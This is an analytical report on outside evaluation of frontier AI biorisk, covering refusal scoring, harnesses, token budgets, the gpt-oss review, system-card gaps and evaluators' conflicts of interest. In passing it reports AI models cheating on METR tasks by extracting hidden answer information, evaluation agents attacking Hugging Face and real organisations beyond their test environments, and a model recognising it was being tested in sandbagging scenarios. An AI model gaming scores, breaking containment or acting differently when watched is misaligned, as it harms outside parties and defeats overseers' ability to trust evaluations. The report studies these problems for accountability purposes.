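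The result does not show whether users of the released product can do the same. After the limited release, SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards on BioTIER. The model answered 99 per cent of the safe prompts but refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk ones. The best systems refuse over 90 per cent. To judge the risk, a developer needs to know both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

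### How to count a refusal

When no helpful-only model is available, evaluators try to correct for refusals arithmetically. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 per cent on the World-Class Bio questions it answered and refused about 16 per cent. If refusals count as wrong, its score is

0.84 × 57.2 ≈ 48 per cent.

If every refusal counts as correct, the score is 48 + 16 = 64 per cent. The "refusal-corrected" score of 57.2 per cent leaves out the refused questions. This assumes the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered.

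How evaluators count refusals can change which model looks stronger. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent on the same test and refused 4.9 per cent. It beats GPT-5.4 by five points if refusals count as wrong, but trails it by about one point after correction for refusals.

The way refusals are scored can also move a model across a risk threshold, as it did with GPT-Rosalind-6. On the Gryphon multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent, or 83.8 per cent when OpenAI treated refusals and evasive answers as correct. If OpenAI had originally marked all of these wrong, they made up 18.8 per cent of the total. Leaving them out gives 65 / 0.812, or 80 per cent, which is OpenAI's indicative threshold. The same answers put the model below, on or above the threshold, depending on whether refusals are marked wrong, left out or marked correct. Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it cannot distinguish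 a capable model from one that lacks the knowledge and often refuses.

The corrected score can also be wrong, because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. If GPT-5.4 would have got only 30 per cent of the refused questions right, its true score would be about 53 per cent rather than 57.

A high refusal rate also leaves little to measure. Anthropic's Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions it answered, but it answered fewer than a tenth of them. *ABC-Bench* marks results as low-confidence when a model refuses half or more of the attempts, and gives a stronger warning at 90 per cent or more. On its screening task, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models refused every attempt, so they have no corrected score.

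A refusal can also contain an answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined an ABLE task, offered a harmless alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. On some tasks, its average score was higher than the proportion of runs without a refusal, so some refusals must have earned credit. SecureBio's correction discards every run that contains a refusal, including these runs in which the safeguard failed. Evaluators should publish the uncorrected score, the corrected score and the refusal rate together, and treat all three as a stopgap until they can test a helpful-only model.

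### The harness and the budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should choose a harness based on the claim they want to make. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set. To test safeguards, they need a harness as good as the one a determined attacker would build.

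A weak harness can hide an ability completely. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better at breaking into simulated computer networks with a harness that condensed its earlier work as the task went on, so that it did not lose track. OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in its own harness, Codex. It describes Codex as a minimum, and evaluators may use a stronger harness.

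Evaluators also usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) the model can use in one attempt, and this limit affects the results. OpenAI cites a UK AISI evaluation on simulated networks in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so even that result was a lower bound. OpenAI does not state whether the 59 per cent is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a model originally succeeded 20 per cent of the time, a relative gain would raise its success rate to about 32 per cent, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to 79 per cent.

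UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier experiments with the security company Irregular, in which each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same amount. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve a further 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a single attempt is affordable, but hundreds of attempts on many tasks add up.

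It is uncertain how far this applies to biology. AISI cautions that its evidence comes only from cybersecurity, and that METR's results suggest the effect may not hold for all software tasks. A model attacking a simulated network can see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, but with most biological problems it would have to wait for an experiment. On SecureBio's knowledge questions, the harness made almost no difference. Without Codex, Sol scored about 54 per cent on VCT and 60 per cent on the molecular biology test, almost the same as its best reported scores.

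The setup matters more when a biological task does give quick feedback. In three laboratory trials for *ABC-Bench*, o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote programs for a robot to assemble DNA. A person ran each program and passed any error messages back to the model until the program worked, and all three assemblies succeeded. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it did not always check its work, although it had the software to do so. A harness that forced the model to run each program before submitting it might have closed much of the gap.

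### Should an evaluator take the developer's advice?

The developer knows better than anyone how to get the best performance from its model, so its advice is valuable to evaluators. But it may want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, which gives evaluators reason to doubt that advice.

The evaluator can check the advice by running the test with and without it. If the developer's method raises the score and the model has not cheated or seen the answers, the extra ability is usually real, whatever the developer's motives. The evaluator can discard a method that lowers the score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports the success rate of the best-performing harness. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for Sol but kept control of its methods, and it also published scores without Codex.

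A developer's advice compromises a test when it replaces the evaluator's own attempts. An evaluator with six working days may have time for only one setup. If it uses the developer's, a baseline that OpenAI intended as a minimum becomes the whole test, and the evaluator shares the preparedness team's blind spots, which outside testing should avoid. For comparisons between companies, OpenAI suggests Codex, whose code is public, as a possible common harness, but Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than its competitors'. A fairer comparison would test every model in both a neutral harness and the one its developer recommends.

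An evaluator can also come to depend on the developer after the test. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks with its own harness. OpenAI gave METR a helpful-only version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, which is better access than most evaluators get. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the attempts with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

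METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but it makes the conclusion less independent than the test. METR also notes that the wording of a harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The harness with the highest score is therefore not always the best one, and someone has to read the transcripts to see how the model got its score.

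The developer should supply the helpful-only model, the computing power and written advice on elicitation. The outside evaluator should choose the final settings and run its own setup as well as the one the developer recommends.

### When a test reaches the outside world

An agent that can use tools may do damage while evaluators are testing it. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July 2026 that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Some of the year's incidents are tied to Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and announced in August that it had also paused its riskier training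 environments for several weeks.

These incidents show a drawback of outside testing. The evaluator often builds the environment the agent works in, and the developer may not be able to check all of its internet connections.

Keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. Sol's cheating on METR's tasks was a milder form of the same behaviour, and it stayed inside the test. OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

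The incidents are too few, and too different from one another, to show whether developers or outsiders contain their tests better. Halting external evaluations would remove the independent check while developers still have to make decisions about new models. Requiring the same containment of everyone would be safer. Before a test begins, a person who did not build the environment should confirm that the agent can reach only what the task requires, and someone should have the authority to stop the run.

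Biology evaluators need these precautions too. SecureBio's agents can run programs and, in many tasks, search the web. A helpful-only model will not refuse a harmful step. The developer can monitor the model's activity on its own servers and cut off access, but the evaluator is responsible for the tools and connections it adds. The two should agree in advance on who watches the run and how quickly each must warn the other.

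## Checking the results and turning them into a risk rating

Before test scores become a risk rating, someone should check that the developer measured the right thing properly, and someone has to decide how much danger the scores imply. Outside evaluators mostly help with the checking, and the developer makes the decision.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss, which allowed anyone to train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

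OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which nearly eliminated refusals without reducing the model's general abilities. It then trained the model to research biology questions on the web. The training material included laboratory procedures in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted errors. gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

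The retrained model was roughly as capable as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on Gryphon's multiple-choice test and did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On SecureBio's four knowledge tests, it averaged close to o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain DeepSeek R1 or the other open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

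Because OpenAI thought few outsiders could repeat the retraining, it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods instead. SecureBio also tested the retrained model, so outsiders checked the measurement but not the training. This gap matters because if OpenAI had trained the model badly, gpt-oss would have looked safer than it was, and tests of the finished model might not have revealed this.

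According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, SecureBio found the retrained model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1 but less reliable and thorough than o3. Two open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio's assessment, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them on its own. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the dangerous abilities of open models relies partly on that comparison.

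The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model that OpenAI had already retrained in this way. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days. The review took place early enough for outsiders to change the experiment, but they were judging a method that OpenAI had tried on a different model. METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights.

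The first six recommendations in this table are those that METR considered highly urgent. The last three are urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that results on ProtocolQA, the test on faulty laboratory procedures, are robust | Adopted: corrected a version that overestimated performance, retested the models and added a similar unpublished test |
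| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Adopted: added the procedures with inserted errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing power per question | Adopted, though METR found such results for only one evaluation |
| State the attacker's assumed budget, skills and data | Adopted |
| Distinguish refusals from lack of ability | Adopted |
| Publish clear criteria for a High rating | Partly adopted, in METR's view |
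| Give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best | Declined: OpenAI expected little gain |
| Remove ProtocolQA from the criteria | Declined: it measured something the other tests did not |
| Estimate how far open models could fill the gaps where closed models refuse | Declined: closed models rarely refused the harmless test questions |

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI says it adopted 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's as adopted, while METR counts eight. The disputed one is probably the request for clear criteria. OpenAI states in the model card that it clarified them, but METR objects that OpenAI still had not published which results would make a model High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had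 registered them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not how close the model had come to High.

The missing criteria matter because the ProtocolQA result may have determined the rating. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, and the retrained gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA. If the retrained model had passed, OpenAI might have had to rate gpt-oss High. A High model needs safeguards against misuse, but an attacker can remove them with further training once the weights are public.

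### Tests by a competitor

OpenAI's argument that outsiders lack the infrastructure does not apply to its competitors. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their own in-house evaluations, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic ran them with some of the safeguards around OpenAI's models switched off. VentureBeat reports that, according to both companies, reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4 resisted attempts to get past their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

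OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and said it would help keep developers' models facing new and challenging tests. But it came too late to affect a release, because both companies tested models that were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. The tests also mainly concerned how the models behave, not whether they could help someone make a biological weapon.

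A competitor could still check a developer's results by retraining the model, which METR and SecureBio could not do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, for example, Anthropic could have retrained it with its own methods and compared the result with OpenAI's. Developers would be reluctant to give a competitor the weights of a closed model, but OpenAI was about to publish the gpt-oss weights anyway.

### From scores to a rating

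The Safety Advisory Group received METR's recommendations on gpt-oss as well as OpenAI's test results. Under its framework, OpenAI must consider all the available evidence, so no combination of scores automatically produces a rating.

The rating also depends on how much proof the company requires. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution. Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May for a similar reason, explaining that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). Under this approach, a model gets the stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that it does not need them.

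A few weeks after its decision on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI rated gpt-oss below High, although a retrained version performed about as well as o3, and o3 had passed three of four expert baselines. The two decisions may be consistent, since ChatGPT Agent did better than o3 on SecureBio's hardest questions. But OpenAI had much more to lose from caution with gpt-oss. It could add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and still release it, whereas a High rating would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss.

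Later ratings also raise doubts about the role of ProtocolQA. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored below the expert consensus of 54 per cent, yet OpenAI treats both as High, so failing ProtocolQA is not enough to keep a model below High. OpenAI may still be applying a consistent rule, since the retrained gpt-oss also failed TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, while Sol passed it. But outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published a rule.

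### Two accounts of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 appear both in its own report and in OpenAI's system card, so readers can compare the two accounts. OpenAI's summary largely repeats the wording of SecureBio's report. One sentence in the card begins "Overall, we found", where "we" evidently means SecureBio.

| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Better than the experts, with a score for each test | Better than the experts, without SecureBio's scores |
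| Refusals | Relatively robust, but weaker when testers rephrased a request | Relatively robust |
| Content of refusals | Some contained part of the answer | Not mentioned |
| Determined attempts to get past safeguards | Not tested systematically | Not tested systematically |
| Main remaining concern | Sophisticated planning by experts | Sophisticated planning by experts |
| Risk rating | None | High |

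To its credit, OpenAI included SecureBio's main concern in full, but it left out two findings about how weak the refusals were. Both bear on whether the safeguards were adequate for a release. Someone who read only the card would think the refusals were stronger than SecureBio found them to be.

Another difference is that SecureBio worried most about help for experienced people, while the High rating is about help for novices. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5 was probably of limited value to novices because it tended not to give practical details, but that experienced people could use it to identify bottlenecks in their research and choose a direction. Help for experts falls mainly under the Critical threshold. In the card, OpenAI explains why GPT-5.5 is below Critical in cybersecurity. For biology, it reports weak results on two design tasks but does not explain what they imply for the Critical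 threshold.

### Why high scores leave the risk uncertain

Even an accurate score may be weak evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon. In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI examined eight developers' biology evaluations. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Most of the published sets were saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between them. The main exception was SecureBio's virology test, VCT.

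Ho and Berg argue that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that scores badly probably adds little risk, but one that scores well may still be of little use to an attacker, because the questions omit many of the difficulties of real laboratory work. With ProtocolQA, for example, an attacker could look up the correct version of the faulty procedure.

In December 2025, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated". Cai works at SecureBio, which makes several of them. VCT can still rank models, because even GPT-5.6 Sol scored only a little over 50% on it.

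Ho and Berg also discuss sceptics' objections that laboratory work requires physical skills learned only through practice, and that an attacker needs an equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Written tests hardly address either obstacle. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they think Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the evaluations could not rule out the danger.

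The trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues addressed the first objection by having 153 novices carry out tasks in a laboratory. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with access and five without.

These numbers are too small to show that AI was useless. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The completion rate also cannot show whether AI helped the many people who did not finish the sequence get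 further than they would have without it.

The trial's design could also bias the estimate of real-world uplift in either direction. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory studies may overestimate uplift if they supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, as this trial did, and may underestimate it if they are too short or their participants are less determined than a real attacker. This trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for a study but perhaps not for someone planning an attack. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, because OpenAI took that precaution without claiming to have proof.

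### Deciding what counts as a success

Some of the uncertainty comes from how evaluators mark the answers. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's task length at about 13 hours, using the same measure it later used for GPT-5.6 Sol. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts. According to OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, the estimate fell to about six hours when METR stopped counting those attempts as successes, although the model's work hadn't changed. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, the reviewers' decision about cheating would have determined whether the model crossed it.

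Whether to count a success reached by a shortcut depends on what the shortcut would achieve outside the test. Tricking the scoring program produces nothing an attacker could use. But a model that reaches the real goal by an unexpected route has shown a dangerous ability, and disqualifying that attempt would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. This is especially important when a developer scores its own model.

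Evaluators must also judge whether a low score reflects a model's ability or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 in scenarios suggesting that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its behaviour, compared with in none of the control samples. It may have answered honestly partly because it suspected a test, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this possibility.

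### What system cards leave out

People who took no part in an evaluation usually have to judge it from the system card. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists the information they need. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the questions and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, the baselines, and the interpretation of the results. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body and include a statement from that body in the card. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a card can meet every criterion even if the test was badly designed.

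*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. The three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they invited the companies to dispute their findings. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 relevant criteria, Anthropic's Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19.

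Seven criteria were not met in any of the reports. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues give three examples of how missing details affect what a reader can conclude:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Published expert scores would have shown that it beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.
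- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on SecureBio's virology questions in single-choice form. In the harder form that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 only 35 per cent, so the easier format had hidden real progress.
- Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required simple recall or complex planning.

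Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations sorts it into tiers for the public, for trusted experts, and for the few parties who need it to manage the risk. The Forum, which represents the developers, recommends publishing one example question from each question set, with the sensitive parts removed if necessary, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit one. It reserves details of elicitation for trusted experts because its participants could not agree on whether to publish them. It also reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did when it rated gpt-oss below High.

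The 2026 system cards are better in some respects. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes the experts behind several baselines, reports the Gryphon score with refusals counted in two ways, and gives numerical thresholds for several tests. It also says it had decided in advance to investigate a 30 per cent rise in the model's biochemistry score, but the score rose by only 1.35 percentage points. In 2026, OpenAI also disclosed its 80 per cent indicative threshold for the Gryphon test, the kind of information METR had requested the year before.

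The biology section of the GPT-5.5 card still has the three main gaps. It gives no complete example question, describes elicitation only in general terms, and does not explain which combination of results would have changed the rating. The virology baseline is also confusing. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI gave an average human score of 40 per cent for 350 SecureBio questions. For GPT-5.5, it again describes 350 questions but gives a median expert score of 22.1 per cent, which matches the expert baseline for SecureBio's harder format. OpenAI has probably switched to that format, but the GPT-5.5 card still calls the test multiple-choice and mentions no change.

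Thresholds can also change from one card to the next. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50 per cent on the protein-binding test and at an 80 per cent win rate on the DNA design test. For GPT-5.6, it set them at 30 and 90 per cent. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes, including the expert survey it used for GPT-5.6. But a developer that sees the scores first could choose a threshold to fit the rating it wants. METR suggests that developers share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running tests that use them.

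## Conflicts of interest on both sides

Outside evaluators, like developers, have reasons to prefer a particular result. Developers pay some of them, and donors support others. A conflict of interest is more serious the more someone gains from a particular result, the more easily they could bring it about, and the less likely anyone is to find out.

### What a developer gains from a low rating

A low rating saves a developer the cost of stronger safeguards and the delay of building them, during which competitors could release their own models.

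Once a developer has built the safeguards that a High rating requires, it can reuse most of them for its next model, so another High rating adds little burden and is weak evidence of the developer's honesty. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, is better evidence.

The temptation is now greatest just below the Critical and CB-2 thresholds. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 weeks after making that threshold more demanding. The timing alone does not show that the model's results influenced the new wording, but a company that writes and applies its own definition will find it hard to prove that they didn't.

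A developer can lower a model's score without falsifying anything, because it chooses the version of the model, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and the human baseline. It can defend almost any of these choices individually, but if they all lower the score, the combined effect may be large. Thurnherr and colleagues also mention the cruder method of training or prompting a model to hide an ability or aim for a particular score.

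Before a release, the developer's own staff and any outside evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model are the most likely to notice if its ability has been underestimated. After the release, outsiders can usually test only the product with its safeguards on, so an underestimate could go unnoticed for a long time. gpt-oss was an exception because anyone could download and retrain it, so a badly wrong rating would probably have been discovered.

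### Alarming results as publicity

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results suit a developer because they make its model look powerful. Evidence that a model can scheme supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI, and a warning about biological or cyber risk implies that the model is skilled in those fields. Developers can encourage alarming findings through the access they grant and the results they feature in system cards. The media also reward these findings, and Leicht thinks a dangerous behaviour makes almost as good a headline if the model shows it 1 per cent of the time as if it shows it half the time.

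Leicht's argument dates from when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, and it has since become stronger in biology. The organisations that use GPT-Rosalind-6 want a model that can troubleshoot an experiment or design a protein. OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests measure these same abilities, so a high score is evidence that the model is useful to customers as well as evidence that it could be dangerous.

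A developer has reason both to report high scores, which bring publicity, and to interpret them mildly, because safeguards are costly. The most convenient result for it is therefore an impressive score with a rating that requires no new safeguards. If so, the scores in a system card deserve more trust than its explanations of why a high score does not amount to a higher rating.

But publicity is a poor explanation for developers' most expensive decisions, such as delaying a release or refusing to answer paying customers' questions. A company that only wanted attention could publish an alarming evaluation score without doing either.

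### Do liability and reputation reward accuracy?

Developers can reply that they have more to lose than anyone from underrating a model's danger. If someone used a model to cause an epidemic, its developer could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of its customers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable, though it does not make the argument from self-interest. OpenAI also says it consulted outside experts at every stage of the work.

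Whether the fear of punishment is enough depends on the chance of being caught. In the simplest model, a company gains G by understating a risk and loses L if someone finds out, which happens with probability p. Understating pays if

G > p × L.

To deter the company, a penalty has to exceed twice the gain if the chance of discovery is one in two, and 20 times the gain if the chance is one in 20. The gain from an early release is immediate and fairly certain, but the loss comes only if an attack happens and investigators trace it to the model.

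Liability has a further limit, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. The threat of bankruptcy is the same whether an attack kills thousands of people or millions, so liability gives a developer too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

Concern for reputation influences developers faster than the threat of lawsuits, but only when outsiders can check a developer's rating. Giving evaluators a helpful-only model would therefore do more to keep the rating accurate than warning the developer about future lawsuits. It would also help an honest developer, which currently has no good way to distinguish itself from a careless one.

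### What outside evaluators stand to gain

Outside evaluators have conflicts of their own, and these do not all pull in the same direction.

| Source of the conflict | Findings it favours | How an evaluator could act on it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Mild | Soften the wording or stop testing early | Another evaluator with the same model |
| Access to future models | Mild | Leave out criticism of the developer | Hardly anyone, since developers issue invitations in private |
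| Other business with a developer | Mild | Avoid findings that could upset a larger contract | Readers, if both parties disclose the business |
| Jobs at developers | Mild | Avoid a dispute with a possible employer | Colleagues on the same assessment |
| Donors who worry about AI | Alarming | Choose frightening tasks and emphasise the highest scores | The developer, which has every reason to object |

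Errors that overstate a model's danger are more likely to be discovered than errors that understate it. A developer has the model, the staff and the motive to contest an unfairly bad report. A report that is too mild suits both the developer and the evaluator, and the public cannot repeat the tests.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a steady flow of work from developers may produce favourable assessments to keep their customers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, and accepts no money for other assessments. Apollo Research instead says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that clients should generally pay evaluators the market rate until the field finds a better arrangement. SecureBio and Apollo both refuse payment that depends on the results.

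That rule prevents the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator still knows that a satisfied client is more likely to return. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one as a client is serious. Losing access to unreleased models may be worse than losing the fee, because a nonprofit can replace a developer's money with a grant but can't get the models from a donor. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore depends on the developer inviting it back.

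### Other business with the same clients

Gryphon Scientific's incentives changed when it became part of Deloitte. As a small consultancy, it depended on its reputation in biosecurity. Deloitte sells many kinds of work, and its fee for writing biology questions could be tiny compared with a consulting or technology contract with the same developer. If Deloitte had such a contract, nobody would need to pressure the biologists, because they would already know the developer was an important client. A system card that names Deloitte should therefore state what other business Deloitte has with the developer, or that it has none.

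Gryphon usually does not decide the rating, which limits the damage a conflict of interest could do. A firm that wanted to please its client could still write harder questions or a stricter rubric, but other biologists could detect this if OpenAI let them see both.

SecureBio has a large financial tie to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the OpenAI company and has almost the same board members. In 2026, the Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The money is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three.

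According to SecureBio, only its Detection division may spend the grant, and the AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may publish. These protections are sensible, but the executive director is still responsible for both divisions. Apollo Research has a stricter rule. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, though it does accept payment for the evaluations. This rule might also exclude a grant from a foundation that owns part of a developer, depending on how it is interpreted.

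In April 2026, while the Foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio reported that some of GPT-5.5's refusals contained part of the answer. An evaluator determined to please OpenAI would have been unlikely to publish this finding then. But this is a single report, and it can't show whether SecureBio would have worded it more sharply without the grant. Evaluators who are aware of such a conflict could also overcorrect and judge the client too harshly.

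A developer can also invest in a company that has helped it with testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the biotechnology company Helix Nano had worked with OpenAI on tests for biological risk. Helix Nano later spun off a biosecurity company, Red Queen Bio, and OpenAI led the new company's $15 million funding round. TechRider.ro's *OpenAI va investi într-un startup care are ca scop blocarea actorilor*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and board member Nicole Seligman were already investors in Helix Nano and would receive shares in Red Queen Bio. Kwon had an indirect stake, which OpenAI valued at less than $2,500.

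OpenAI responded that its head of compliance and the directors without a conflict had reviewed the investment, and that management had played no part in approving it. This answers the suspicion that executives used company money to benefit themselves, but not the concern that other biology firms may now see work on a developer's evaluations as a way to attract its investment.

### Testing for developers and for the regulator

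SecureBio also works for the authorities that oversee its clients. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations to support the EU's AI Act. It belongs to a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Equistamp and Nemesys Insights, one of the companies behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests such as VCT, write new ones for areas that lack them, measure how well human experts do, and build the infrastructure to run the tests. It calls this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US institute CAISI.

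Public money makes SecureBio less dependent on developers. The Commission also benefits because it gets tests that specialists have already used on many models.

The drawback is that if the Commission tested a model with the part of VCT that SecureBio shares with developers, the model's developer could have seen the questions long before. The Commission would need its own holdout set, which SecureBio should not reuse for commercial clients. The staff who write that set should probably not work on assessments for developers at the same time.

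SecureBio both helps developers build safeguards and tests them, so it might also have to judge its own work. If a safeguard it helped build failed, a harsh report would partly criticize SecureBio itself. Another evaluator should test those safeguards.

### Staff and donors

Developers want to hire the people who know how to test frontier models, so an evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid a quarrel with them. SecureBio researchers helped write the study of novices doing biology tasks at a computer. One of their co-authors worked at the data company Scale AI at the time, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that he has been a research programme manager at OpenAI since June. The study gives no sign of leniency, since it reported a large gain from AI, and one move doesn't show how common such moves are.

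People who leave a developer to join an outside evaluator may still own shares in the developer, which creates a financial conflict of interest. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's models. This is easier for a large organisation than for a small one, where the person with the shares may be the only specialist in a method.

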